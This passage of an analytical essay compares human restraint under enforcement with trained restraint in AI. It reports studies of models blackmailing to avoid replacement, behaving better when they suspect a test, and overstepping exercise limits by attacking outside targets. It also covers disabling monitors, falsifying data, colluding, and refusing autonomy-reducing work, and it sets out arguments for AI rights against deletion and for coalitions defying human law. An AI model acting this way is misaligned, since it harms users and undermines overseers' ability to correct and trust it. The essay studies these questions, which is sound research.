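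Belief in a supernatural watcher still depends on other people, since parents, priests and rituals must keep it alive. A community that stopped its ceremonies would not lose this belief overnight, the way Copenhagen lost its police, but its children might grow up without it.

### When each effect prevails, and over what time

Enforcement seems to replace inner restraint when it makes a good upbringing unnecessary or makes doing wrong look like something people can pay for. It is more likely to reinforce inner restraint when it keeps people who follow a rule from losing out to those who break it, but leaves many of their choices unchecked. The courts Tabellini describes do this by catching some but not all cheating between strangers, which reduces what people who already value honesty lose by being honest. The village monitors Ostrom describes do something similar when they assure people who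 share a resource that others are taking only their share.

The two effects also operate over different periods. A new penalty can change what people think a rule means within weeks, as in Haifa, and an hour of rewarded cooperation can make people more generous a few minutes later. Changes in what parents teach take at least a generation, and the Kuba results suggest that they may last for several more. The evidence for the short-term effects is stronger because experimenters assigned the conditions at random. The evidence for the long-term effects consists of small samples from a single kingdom and correlations between countries, and the two disagree. An institution could also have both effects if the first generation picks up good habits under the new rules and later parents see less reason to teach them.

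A government cannot easily tell whether its institutions strengthen or weaken inner restraint, because people under good enforcement behave well in either case. It would have to look at behavior where enforcement does not reach, such as in a private die game or when diplomats park in a foreign city. The parking record of Norwegian diplomats in New York suggests that people from countries with strong institutions can still have restraint of their own.

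## The inference from human restraint to AI

For years Norwegian diplomats kept New York's parking rules without enforcement, and Kuwaiti diplomats did not. Developers of artificial intelligence would like to know which of the two a well-trained system will resemble when nobody checks its work. They rely mainly on training to make a system respect limits, and the tendency that training produces is its trained restraint. A common argument for keeping up the checks moves from people to machines in five steps:

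1. People show restraint only where others continue to enforce rules.
2. Their restraint weakens when enforcement lapses.
3. So evolution and upbringing have not fully instilled restraint in people.
4. Training an AI system resembles evolution and upbringing in the respect that matters.
5. So trained restraint will also need continuing outside pressure.

### What the human evidence supports

Nobody has found a society whose members do not enforce rules. Even the Ju/'hoansi, who punished mostly with words, sanctioned offenders frequently. Premise 1 is therefore true as a description of where people live, but this does not show that enforcement is necessary. Every large city has a fire brigade, for example, yet most of its houses would still be standing after a year without one.

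Premise 1 is false as a claim about the moment of choice. Many employees tried to return wallets with money in them, and people who rolled a die in private gave up most of what they could have gained by lying. All of these people had grown up under enforcement, so the experiments do not show whether restraint could form without it. The argument therefore has to rest on what happens when enforcement stops.

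Premise 2 has better support, but the evidence mostly concerns groups. The thefts in Copenhagen suggest that a group's average restraint can fall because a few members behave worse, even if nobody's character changes.

This makes the inference from people to AI harder than it looks. Suppose 1,000 citizens face the same temptation, and 50 of them resist it only because of the police. If the police vanish, those 50 offend. Running 1,000 copies of one AI model is in effect copying a single citizen 1,000 times. If that citizen is one of the 50, every copy offends when oversight ends; otherwise none does. Real results would be less stark, because copies receive different instructions and their outputs vary at random. Still, the share of people who would offend without police gives at most rough odds that training has produced a model that would offend without oversight.

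Premise 3 follows for some people and some rules. It does not show that evolution and upbringing had reached their limit. In the simulations by Odouard and colleagues, selection limited conscience by removing the members who always cooperated when unobserved. Parents may also instill less restraint than they could, if the Kuba results mean that institutions can reduce what parents teach. People who have always lived under such institutions would then show less restraint than upbringing alone could have produced.

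### Training compared with upbringing

To build a chatbot, a developer usually trains a model to predict text, most of it written by people. Then, in a stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the developer adjusts the first model until its answers score well.

Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, gives a reason to compare training a language model with upbringing rather than with ordinary engineering. A lift follows no instructions and is safe because engineers built it to move within certain limits. Training builds no such limits into a language model. It changes how likely the model is to give various responses, and the model still has to interpret a safety rule and weigh it against everything else in its situation. A child who has learned not to steal has to do the same with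 that rule, and can also find exceptions to it.

Parents and developers share a further problem, since both teach by responding to behaviour they can see. A child punished for every lie their parents discover may learn to be honest or to lie better. Training likewise rewards answers that raters approve of, whether or not the raters are right. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai et al., 2026) cites a game-playing system trained on levels where a coin was always at the right-hand end. Nobody could have told from its behaviour in training whether it had learned to get the coin or to run to the right-hand end. When researchers moved the coin, the system ran past it.

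In other ways developers are better placed than parents or natural selection. They can reward restraint even when it makes a system less successful at its task, whereas natural selection favoured restraint only where it improved reproductive success. They can put a model through the same temptation thousands of times and discard the versions that fail. They can also examine the model's internal workings, though researchers only partly understand them. Parents, however, start with a child who already looks for rules and resents it when others break them, and neighbours continue the teaching for decades.

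Premise 4 is right that restraint is difficult to teach from observed behaviour, but it gives no reason to think that training must have the same limits as upbringing. It therefore supports only the weaker conclusion that developers can't infer from good behaviour under supervision that a system will behave well without it, which is a reason to keep supervising. Scale is another reason. If AI agents take ten million consequential actions a day and trained restraint fails once in a million, there will be ten breaches a day for someone to notice. Upbringing rarely produces restraint that reliable, but the ten breaches might still be serious.

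### Matching the parts

The comparison is easier to judge one part at a time.

| In human societies | Nearest counterpart for AI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Upbringing | Training | A model's weights stay fixed until the next update |
| Neighbours who notice offences | Automated monitors and human reviewers | The monitors may be copies of the system they watch |
| Fines, shunning, prison | Loss of access, shutdown, retraining | A penalty deters only a system whose choices respond to the loss |
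| Courts | Courts and regulators | They penalise the company, not the system |

The difference in the last row is the least troublesome, because a company that expects to pay for its system's offences has a reason to restrain it, much as Enga relatives who help pay compensation have a reason to restrain their kin. The other differences affect how enforcement works.

A fine deters a miller because he wants the money. If an AI system would gain 12 units of whatever it pursues by breaking a rule, and a token is worth only 0.1 units to its goal, a fine of 20 tokens amounts to 2 units and the system breaks the rule. Suspension would deter a system with an unfinished task but not one that had just finished. Sekatskaya argues that a threat to modify or delete an AI system works only if the system values its own continued existence and its designers keep a permanent advantage over it in information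 and physical power. Sekatskaya thinks that current models already meet the first condition, citing experiments in which a model gave different answers when it inferred that nobody was monitoring it. Sekatskaya also thinks that people cannot keep the advantage for ever.

Suspending or retraining an AI system can protect people even if it deters nothing. A suspended system cannot repeat the offence, and a retrained one may no longer tend to commit it. But if the threat of retraining does deter a system, it also gives the system a reason to hide whatever would lead to retraining, which makes offences harder to detect.

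Human enforcement also relies on enforcers being different people. Suppose a monitor misses one harmful act in ten. Three monitors that make independent mistakes will all miss the same act only once in a thousand. Three copies of one model are likely to miss the same acts, and if they always do, the group still misses one in ten. If the offender is a copy as well, whatever led it to break the rule may lead the monitors to excuse it. It is also unclear whom a sanction reaches, because an operator who shuts down one copy leaves thousands running. Sekatskaya leaves open how a legal system should count agents that can be copied.

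A model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, do not change between updates. A villager remembers a fine, but a model keeps nothing from one session to the next unless the developer stores a record for it to read or uses the episode in later training. Punishing a single instance may therefore teach the model nothing.

A model's weights stay the same unless someone alters them, so its restraint cannot wear away with time alone, the way the restraint of some diplomats in New York may have. It could still fail in unfamiliar situations, because of the notes that a long-running agent builds up, or when the developer replaces the model. Developers replace their models regularly, and each new model has to acquire its restraint in training. A developer that stopped investing in restraint could therefore see within a few releases the decline that takes decades in the theoretical model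 of acolytes and opportunists.

### Penalties that change the payoffs

Pierucci and colleagues accept most of the five-step argument and build a proposal on it. They borrow a distinction from Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom, who analysed the grammar of institutions in 1995. A norm tells certain people what they must do and when, and a rule adds an "or else". Training gives AI systems norms, so compliance depends on whether the system has taken them up. Pierucci and colleagues want to add the "or else" from outside. Their formula for a player's payoff under an institution is

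*u*ᴵ(*a*) = *u*(*a*) − *S*(*a*),

where *a* stands for what all the players do, *u* is the payoff without the institution, and *S* is the sanction, which is zero for a player who complies. In the four-player game, a sanction of 13 leaves a lone free-rider with 44 − 13 = 31 tokens, one less than he would have earned by giving. Any sanction above 12, the gain from free-riding, has this effect.

The formula has no term for the chance of detection, so it applies only if the institution catches every breach. If the institution catches half of them, the sanction must be above 24 to deter, and if it catches one in ten, above 120.

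In the proposed system, one program compares agents' logged actions and messages with a published list of forbidden acts, and another imposes the penalties. An agent might move from active to warned, then fined, then suspended, and return to active after a period of good conduct. These steps resemble the penalties in Ostrom's villages, where small fines were enough because most people would comply if others did. Pierucci and colleagues note that human institutions can draw on moral commitment, emotion and reputation, and that AI systems may have no reliable equivalent. Their system therefore relies on formal penalties alone, which would have to be much heavier than the villages' fines.

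Proponents of restraining AI agents from outside, through institutions, mainly argue that this approach takes less effort to check. Two agents that are safe separately may behave badly together, so a developer verifying 100 agents from the inside would also have to examine all 4,950 pairs. An institution needs to be checked only once, and after that someone only has to keep track of the 100 agents.

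The formula saves less work than it seems to, because it covers only agents that break a rule alone. Suppose two AI sellers each earn 10 at the competitive price. If one raises its price alone, it loses customers and earns 4, but if both do, each earns 15. Neither gains by acting alone, so the formula requires no sanction, but both would gain by keeping prices high together over repeated sales. A designer who wanted to stop them would need to know what each group of agents could gain by colluding, which brings back some of the work of examining combinations. Pierucci and colleagues regard collusion as one of the main dangers, so this gap matters to their argument.

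They also say that agents may keep any goals they like, as long as the agents do not benefit from misbehaving. That is true only if the penalty takes away something that matters for those goals. A designer who knows nothing about an agent's goals cannot know how large the penalty has to be.

### Institutions inside the system

Chai (2026), in *Alignment as Institutional Design*, proposes building the institution into the AI system. Chai compares training by human feedback to a city without property rights, where order depends on police who watch every transaction. In a city with clear rights and conventions, people mostly cooperate without supervision because conflict would leave them worse off. Chai wants to arrange the parts of an AI system so that misbehaviour puts the part responsible at a disadvantage.

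The design has five modules, for exploration, reasoning, knowledge, rules and adaptation, which compete for a limited supply of computing. Suppose inventing a plausible answer uses 2 units and working out a true one uses 5. A system that only minimizes computing will invent the answer. But if the knowledge module detects a conflict with its records, and the responsible modules lose 4 units in the next round as a result, inventing uses up 6 units in total, one more than answering honestly.

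This works only when the knowledge module has a record that conflicts with the invention. Chai concedes that the modules might converge on bland answers that provoke no conflict and help nobody. The proposal is conceptual, and no experiment shows that the penalties would reach the right module in a large system. Modules that a developer trains together may share blind spots, as copies of a model do.

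The comparison between cities makes design look a little more effective than it is. Copenhagen had clear property rights in 1944, yet thieves emptied flats as soon as the detectives were gone. Chai expects people to oversee the institution permanently, because the surroundings of any system change and its designers make mistakes. People would choose the modules, set the penalties for conflict between them, and watch for signs of drift, such as a rules module that receives hardly any resources.

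### Norms that communities enforce

Other researchers doubt that anyone could complete an AI system's moral education before release, because what counts as acceptable keeps changing. Gillian Hadfield, whose theory with Barry Weingast treats law as a way to coordinate ordinary people's sanctions, takes this view in *Alignment is social*. Developers usually try to find out what individuals prefer and train a model to satisfy those preferences, perhaps after averaging them. Hadfield replies that human societies decide which behaviour is acceptable through informal and formal processes, and that people with different preferences, such as a vegetarian and a butcher, fit their conduct to the result.

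On this basis, Hadfield proposes that developers build agents that can work out which norms apply around them, and train models to justify their behaviour in ways that stand up in debate. Hadfield also proposes that juries of citizens have a say in how models behave.

Joel Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar position in 2024. They think people mostly act by asking what someone like them would do in their situation, and that communities maintain their conventions by sanctioning people who break them. To fit in, an AI system would need to follow the conventions of its setting, which differ between a hospital and a comedy club.

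On this approach, outside pressure provides information as well as deterrence. A newcomer to a village who wants to follow its rules, and needs no threat, still learns what they are from other people's frowns. An AI system with excellent trained restraint would likewise need that information whenever a norm changed. This is a stronger reason to keep AI systems in contact with human institutions than the claim that their trained restraint will decay, and it does not depend on their having selfish motives. But Boyd and Richerson showed that punishment can stabilise harmful norms as easily as useful ones, so a system that conforms to whatever norms the people around it enforce would adopt the harmful ones too.

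Law could provide some of the content. *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (Boeglin, 2026) contrasts law as an umpire, which penalises badly behaved systems, with law as a coach, from which systems can learn. In Boeglin's example, someone asks an AI assistant to book the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, on a night when a motor race has pushed the price to $1,000. Centuries of law about agents and their employers bear on what the assistant should do. The duty of loyalty forbids it to choose a worse room because its developer earns a higher commission, and criminal law forbids it to blackmail the hotelier for a discount, even if the customer would not mind. Statutes and judgements are written down, so a developer can train a model on them. Law used as a coach resembles upbringing, and it reduces the need for sanctions only if the training works.

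### The drive for approval

Steven Byrnes, who researches how the brain's reward system might inform AI safety, thinks most accounts of human restraint overlook its source. He argues that people have an innate drive for approval. They feel good when someone is pleased with what they do and bad when someone is displeased, even when they only imagine an absent person's opinion. According to Byrnes, this is why people take pride in keeping a rule when nobody is looking, and why they want to have desires their friends would admire.

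Byrnes does not think ordinary rewards would produce the same result. If an engineer secretly pressed a reward button whenever she noticed her robot following a rule, he expects the robot would learn to want her to notice it following rules, so it might still break them when she isn't looking. A human child gets a reward from its own mind for following a rule even when no one sees. If Byrnes is right, supervising a system without this drive more closely would improve its behavior only while it is being supervised.

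The hypothesis explains why human enforcement can be so mild. The Ju/'hoansi relied on mockery, which punishes only people who mind it. Restraining an agent indifferent to approval would require material penalties for every rule and near-certain detection. The five-step argument understates the difficulty of restraining such an agent, because human institutions have never had to restrain a population made up mainly of people like that.

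Whether AI systems have a drive for approval depends on how developers build them. Byrnes allows that language models show some of its effects, since they learn to imitate people who have it. Researchers disagree about whether the imitation would survive as models become more capable, and he takes no side because he does not expect language models to lead to human-level AI. He is more confident that systems that learn mainly from rewards of their own would have the drive only if programmers wrote it into them, which nobody yet knows how to do.

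Byrnes's account of the brain is a hypothesis, and one can accept that approval matters without attributing its importance to an inborn reward. Chudek and Henrich, for example, explain shame and pride as parts of an evolved norm psychology. On both accounts, human restraint depends on psychological mechanisms that do not come from upbringing, and this matters more for the inference to AI than which account is correct. If premise 4 compares training with upbringing alone, it leaves those mechanisms out.

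### A contract in place of threats

Sekatskaya draws the opposite practical conclusion from similar premises. If an advanced system values its continued existence, then threatening to delete it unless it shares our values gives it a reason to pretend that it does, and more pressure makes the pretence better.

Sekatskaya's alternative is a social contract between people and AI systems, which would give the systems at least two rights. A right to continuity would make it a crime to delete an AI system, and property rights would let a system own its weights and the computing power it runs on. An AI system that did not fear deletion would have less reason to risk a war. AI systems would also depend on people for power stations and chips. Systems built by different developers in different countries would share an interest in stopping any one of them from seizing control.

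Inner restraint still has a place in this scheme. Sekatskaya imagines a pill that would stop people caring about babies. Someone who cares about them would refuse it even if she were offered a reward and had no punishment to fear, because she judges the offer by her current values. An AI system that can rewrite itself constantly faces this kind of choice, and would keep a concern for people only if that concern were among its values. Otherwise, the contract would have to rely on interests alone.

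Sekatskaya admits that the contract guarantees nothing. Its terms would also remove most of the sanctions people have, because they could no longer suspend or retrain a system without its consent. People would then have to rely for protection on mutual need and on other AI systems. But AI systems would need people less if robots could eventually run the power stations, and the other systems would offer little protection if they were copies of the offender. Sekatskaya proposes to extend the rights gradually as both sides show that they can be trusted. This makes the plan less reckless, but people would still face the original difficulty of telling whether a system is trustworthy or is only waiting for a chance to misbehave.

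The claim that control must fail is also too strong. Sekatskaya reasons that people would have to anticipate every countermeasure to control a cleverer agent forever. Human police do not anticipate every crime, but they can keep order because most citizens are not trying to defeat them. Control of AI could last in the same way if training left most systems with no wish to resist.

### Shared law or shared values

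The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that people should worry less about the values of future machines and more about the laws humans and machines will share. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he answers the philosopher David Chalmers, who had warned that powerful machines with the wrong values would bring disaster. Hanson replies that fearing strangers made sense when people could keep the peace only with those who looked, talked and acted like them, but that trade, contracts, law and treaties now let people live with foreigners whose values they do not share. Each side needs only to know what behaviour to expect from the other and how to translate what it says.

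Similar values can even make things worse. If everyone wants a house by the sea, rich newcomers will outbid the locals, whereas newcomers who prefer mountains will leave the coast alone. Hanson grants that war and theft remain dangers, but he says large-scale peace depends much less on empathy than on ways to make commitments and monitor important acts.

Elsewhere Hanson compares an age of superior machines to choosing a country to retire in. A retired person has few skills to sell and mainly needs the inhabitants to respect property. Hanson thinks that if machines used the same law among themselves as they used with people, human savings could support a comfortable life, even if nobody understood the machines' aims. In this version of the five-step argument, restraint comes almost entirely from outside pressure, and training need only teach machines to obey the law.

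### When the strong can defy the law

The main objection to Hanson goes back to Glaucon in Plato's *Republic*, who said that people agree to laws because they cannot wrong others without being punished. Law protects the weak only while the strong cannot defy it. If AI systems became much more powerful than people, it is not obvious why they would keep respecting human property.

Katja Grace, who researches the long-term effects of AI, shared this doubt and then partly changed her mind. She pointed out that the objection is about one strong machine facing one weak person, but law involves many parties. Under law, a very large group commits to siding with the victim in any smaller conflict, so anyone who attacks the weak has to face everyone else. Even a helpless victim is protected if enough powerful agents uphold the law.

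Suppose people together have 10 units of power and each of nine AI systems also has 10. A system that tries to take the humans' property faces 90 units if all the others uphold the law. To win, it must persuade at least five other systems to join it, which would put 60 units against 40, and any system it approaches may report the plot. Even if all nine systems joined in and shared the humans' 10 units, each would gain only about 1.1. They would also have shown that the majority can rob a minority. A system that estimated a one-in-five added risk of being robbed next would expect to lose 2 of its own 10 units, more than it had gained.

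Grace thought these reasons would apply to any agents, human or not. She also named two that might not apply to all agents, which were that most people would feel some compassion for the victims and that many go along with the status quo. She thought compassion did not explain much of law's stability, since societies usually treat even hated minorities better than they would without law, but she had not looked into the history closely.

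The example also shows where the reply fails. A single system with more than 50 units needs no allies. If the nine systems are copies of one model and tend to reach the same decision, they act as one system with 90 units, without having to persuade each other. The risk of becoming the next victim also disappears if the line between people and machines is so clear that every system expects the robbery to stop there. Grace therefore preferred a world with many different kinds of AI system and mixtures of person and machine, so that no obvious line existed. Hanson similarly recommends that people and machines live intermingled under the same institutions. A special code of penalties for AI agents, like the one Pierucci and colleagues propose, would work against this advice by helping to mark the line between people and machines.

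The history of slave-owning societies makes the objection stronger than either reply suggests. For centuries, law in these societies protected owners from one another and gave slaves almost no protection, because everyone knew which group they belonged to. Denying slaves protection did not lead owners to turn on one another. Shared law could still protect people if it were already in place and tied to the machines' own dealings before the machines became stronger. But it would have to include people from the start, and the logic of coalitions does not ensure that it will.

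### Safety without perfect values

People's need for institutions can be seen as encouraging. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi estimate that most first-time participants in their die experiment lied at least a little, yet people like these run banks, hospitals and airlines that are mostly safe, because colleagues check the accounts and courts enforce contracts. On this reading, developers need only make an AI system decent enough for ordinary checks to deal with its lapses. They do not need to give it perfect values, which nobody can define.

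Chai draws this lesson explicitly and asks for systems that people can correct. The systems' internal state should be visible, drift should be detectable, and adjustments should have the intended effect. The approach is also suited to moral disagreement, because people who agree on little else can still agree that a system should stop when its operators tell it to.

The hopeful reading depends on conditions that human societies usually meet. One thief can do limited harm, and the police can catch him afterwards because he is no stronger than they are. An AI system that can cause irreversible damage in an hour, or outmanoeuvre its monitors, would leave no chance for correction. The more powerful a system is, the more reliable its values therefore need to be, and a standard of honesty that is good enough for a bank clerk may be far too low for such a system.

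The same fine had different effects in Boston and Athens, which suggests that human institutions have never worked through penalties alone. Institutions can restrain people with poor values because people with somewhat better values enforce the rules fairly. Developers increasingly use AI systems to check other AI systems, so the checkers' values will matter even if penalties are enough to restrain the systems they check.

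## What AI systems do with and without enforcement

Researchers can't raise the same child both with and without a police force, but they can run thousands of identical copies of an AI model and change one thing, such as whether there are signs that anyone is checking. Most of these experiments are simulations that last minutes or hours, so they show how trained restraint responds to a change in outside pressure, but not how it would hold up over years.

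### Blackmail in a simulated company

In June 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the best-known experiment, *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of simulations with 16 models from several developers. Newer models have since replaced the ones it tested. In one simulation, the model managed email for an invented company and read that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 96 per cent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent. Anthropic had deliberately closed off most other ways for the model to avoid replacement, so these figures do not estimate how often a model would blackmail anyone in real use.

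In another version, Anthropic told Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test. It used blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it concluded that it was a test. A person who behaves well only when watched would produce similar figures. But Anthropic did not assign the conclusions at random. Opus 4 may have been cautious from the start in the runs where it concluded that it was in a test, in which case the conclusion did not cause the good behaviour.

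### Why recognising a test distorts the results

Suppose a model breaks a rule in 2 per cent of the situations it identifies as tests and in 20 per cent of all others. If it recognises half of a developer's tests, the developer measures a rate of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 20 = 11 per cent. If the next model behaves the same way but recognises nine tests in ten, the measured rate falls to 3.8 per cent, and the new model looks much safer. In real use, where few situations look like tests, both models would break the rule nearly 20 per cent of the time.

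In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, reported training two models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written principles against deception before acting. Covert actions, such as withholding relevant information from a user, fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent of test runs for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. But the models' written reasoning also mentioned more often that the situation might be a test. When the researchers edited such remarks out of the reasoning, covert actions became more common. Part of the fall may therefore have occurred because the models had become better at recognising tests.

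Anthropic had the same problem a month later with Claude Haiku 4.5. It declined to publish full results from the blackmail suite, according to a passage of its report quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. The model had remarked so often that the scenarios were tests that Anthropic did not trust the results to show how the model would behave in real emergencies.

Researchers can also find a pattern in a model's internal activity that distinguishes tests from ordinary use, then weaken it while the model works. This comes closer to assigning the belief that it is being tested at random. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that when Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, misaligned responses sometimes became more frequent. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's later Mythos Preview, the same intervention made that model more willing to help people misuse it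 but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. Even then, it misbehaved less than two earlier Claude models did without any intervention. Recognising tests therefore seems to explain some, but not all, of the good behaviour in them.

The effect doesn't always run in the same direction. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that strengthening the pattern led models to carry out more harmful requests, perhaps because they were trying to please an examiner or expected no real consequences. Weakening it had different effects in different models. A test can therefore make a model more careful, as a watching policeman would, or less careful, as people are when nothing is at stake.

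The UK AI Security Institute has tried to make tests harder to recognise. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models work as research assistants in a simulated AI company, where they could sabotage research on AI safety. The researchers found no sabotage, although two of the models often openly refused some kinds of work, such as research that would reduce a model's autonomy. The simulation imitated a real programming tool. On ordinary tasks, even the most accurate model could tell the simulation from real use only 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

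The sabotage scenarios were easier to recognise. A preliminary version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 13 to 17 per cent of cases, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 27 to 36 per cent. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5, but not Opus 4.5, on situations that resemble the company's own blackmail tests. That may partly explain the gap, though the training could have differed in other ways. Souly and colleagues also warn that a model might sabotage research only when it was highly confident that nobody would catch it. A simulation cannot rule this out if the model has any suspicion that it is being tested.

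### Restraint in newer models

METR, an evaluation organisation, reported that about 700 OpenAI agents under test joined an unauthorised attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on a model it released in September, describes a test that OpenAI built in response. Agents worked on extremely hard security puzzles and could also attack a tempting target outside the assignment. The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol attacked it in 55.4 per cent of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI says it had not trained Astra on this scenario but had penalised cheating in other tasks. If so, some restraint carried over to an unfamiliar situation, much as people carry norms from home into the laboratory. OpenAI warns that the absence of attacks in one test does not show that Astra would respect every limit.

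OpenAI also measured how much an explicit rule adds to training. In simulated office work with traps such as ambiguous instructions, Sol caused harm, such as unauthorised purchases or leaked data, in 18.8 per cent of cases, and Astra in 3.4 per cent. A written policy on when to ask the user for permission cut Sol's rate to 8.0 per cent, but Astra's only to 3.0.

The UK institute found a larger effect of wording. It placed Astra in simulated security exercises where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. When the rules did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the rules forbade internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. This seems closer to the behavior of the dictators in Dana, Weber and Kuang's experiment, who took more when they could avoid knowing what their choice did to the partner, than to a lapse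 in enforcement. But in a group of runs chosen because they were more likely to lead to such attacks, Astra's reasoning addressed the limits of the exercise every time, and Astra still often exceeded them. Its reasoning also often raised the possibility that the environment was simulated. The institute does not yet know whether Astra would have refrained if it had treated the targets as real.

For a more realistic comparison, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models and had Sol and Astra each redo the last step. An automated monitor flagged serious misconduct, such as disabling a monitoring system, in 73 cases for Sol and 34 for Astra. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6 per cent of these tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned a possible test, Astra still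 had about 57 per cent fewer flags than Sol. That suggests a real improvement, although a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

Apollo drew a more cautious conclusion from its own tests of Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, and Sol did so in 36 of 100. Across six test environments, Astra's reasoning mentioned a test in 41 to 51 per cent of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo said that, given this and the short time available, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

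Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that in November 2026 two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, compared how six models behaved in tests and in real use when they met obstacles they should not try to get around, such as a message denying access. The models respected such warnings 10 to 37 percentage points less often in the test than in comparable cases from real use. The reason seems to be what the models thought the test was measuring. When they correctly guessed in their reasoning that it was about respecting warnings, they passed 61.3 per cent of the time. When they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions, they passed 22.8 per cent of the time, perhaps because they thought the warning was a trick.

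In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) found that the model Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated them as a test of its abilities than when it treated them as a test of its limits.

The gap that Hsu and Arnesen found looks more like the result of models misunderstanding the test than of models misbehaving when they think no one is watching. It also doesn't show that models behave well without supervision, because OpenAI runs automated monitors over real use too. The test is still useful for ranking models, since OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that did better in it also tended to do better in real use.

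Stronger evidence of sensitivity to observation comes from a small experiment on Anthropic's newest models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task with an illegitimate shortcut, sometimes adding a sentence identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.1 took the shortcut in 57 per cent of runs without the sentence and 53 per cent with it. Its successor, Fable 5.2, took it in 34 per cent without the sentence and 7 per cent with it. Because the experimenter controlled the sentence, it must have caused the difference. But peralice chose the task because it had given the clearest result in earlier work, and calls the findings very tentative. The sentence may also have worked less as a threat than as information that conduct mattered here as well as results.

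Anthropic's written principles for Claude ask it to behave consistently whether or not it thinks anyone is testing or observing it, in effect what Socrates expected of the just man with the ring. Anthropic's own measurements show how hard this is to check. In 43 per cent of the test conversations with Mythos 5.2, its reviewers found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a choice the model made (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). For three slightly older models, the figures were 32 to 36 per cent. Anthropic did not report whether this awareness made the choices better or worse.

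An AI system's reasoning sometimes cites the risk to its reputation rather than the risk of being punished or failing a test. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi quotes reasoning in which Google's model rejected sabotage because "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper." Participants in the die game who claimed a four to avoid looking greedy showed a similar concern. This motive can restrain a system when nobody is watching, but only as long as it predicts that someone may find out.

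### Choosing a group with sanctions

The agents in the earlier tests usually worked alone, but other researchers have put groups of them into games that economists designed for people. In 2024 Giorgio Piatti and colleagues had agents share a resource, such as a lake with limited fish. The agents could talk to one another but could not impose fines. All but the most capable models usually overused the resource until it collapsed, and even the best groups preserved it in little more than half of runs.

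*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) added sanctions. Seven agents played a public goods game for 15 rounds, and before each round each agent chose a group with or without sanctions, as people had in the experiment by Gürerk and colleagues. Each agent received 20 tokens, and the researchers multiplied a group's contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally among its members. If all seven agents joined one group and gave everything, each earned 32 tokens. An agent that kept its tokens while the other six gave everything earned 20 + 1.6 × 120 / 7 = 47.4, or 15.4 more. In the group with sanctions, each token spent on punishment took three from the target, so the other six could cancel that gain by spending one token each. Members of that group could also spend a token to give another member one token.

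| Model | Average given, out of 20 | Chose the group with sanctions (%) | Gave 5 tokens or fewer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5 | 0 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5 | 29.5 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100 | 0 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9 | 7.2 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6 | 51.4 |
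| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0 | 69.3 |

The first four models in the table answer directly, while developers trained the rest to reason at length before answering. Only Llama matched the people in the original experiment, who gave 18.3 tokens on average. People punished more often than they rewarded, but every model did the opposite, and Llama punished about once for every 17 rewards. Since the Llama agents seldom paid fines, it is hard to say whether they gave willingly or because the group could have fined them.

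o1-mini reasoned much like Glaucon's sceptic. In the group without sanctions, it noted that nothing enforced cooperation and concluded that it would earn the most by giving nothing. Contributions in its groups declined over the game, as they do among people who cannot punish. o3-mini at medium effort always chose the group with sanctions and kept giving about the same amount, whatever the others did. No kind of enforcement seems to have affected it much, which is a different failing from o1-mini's self-interest.

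Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning does not by itself make models more cooperative. However, all five reasoning versions came from OpenAI, and two of them played the game only once. The instructions also gave the agents no goal, so a model trained to solve exam problems could have treated the game as a question about the most profitable strategy, for which the textbook answer is to give nothing. Agents also chose their own group, so sanctions may not have caused the higher contributions. Agents that were going to give anyway may have preferred the group with sanctions.

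### Fines in a simulated market

In a companion paper to *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) set the rules themselves to test that paper's proposal for governing AI agents from outside. Two agents ran competing firms that produced the same two goods, and each firm decided every round how much of each good to make. A good's price fell as the firms' combined output of it rose. Agents told to maximise profit often divide such a market without communicating, each coming to specialise in one good and leaving the other to its rival. The researchers rated this collusion from 0 to 4 by comparing the firms' specialisation and market shares with what competing firms would choose in theory.

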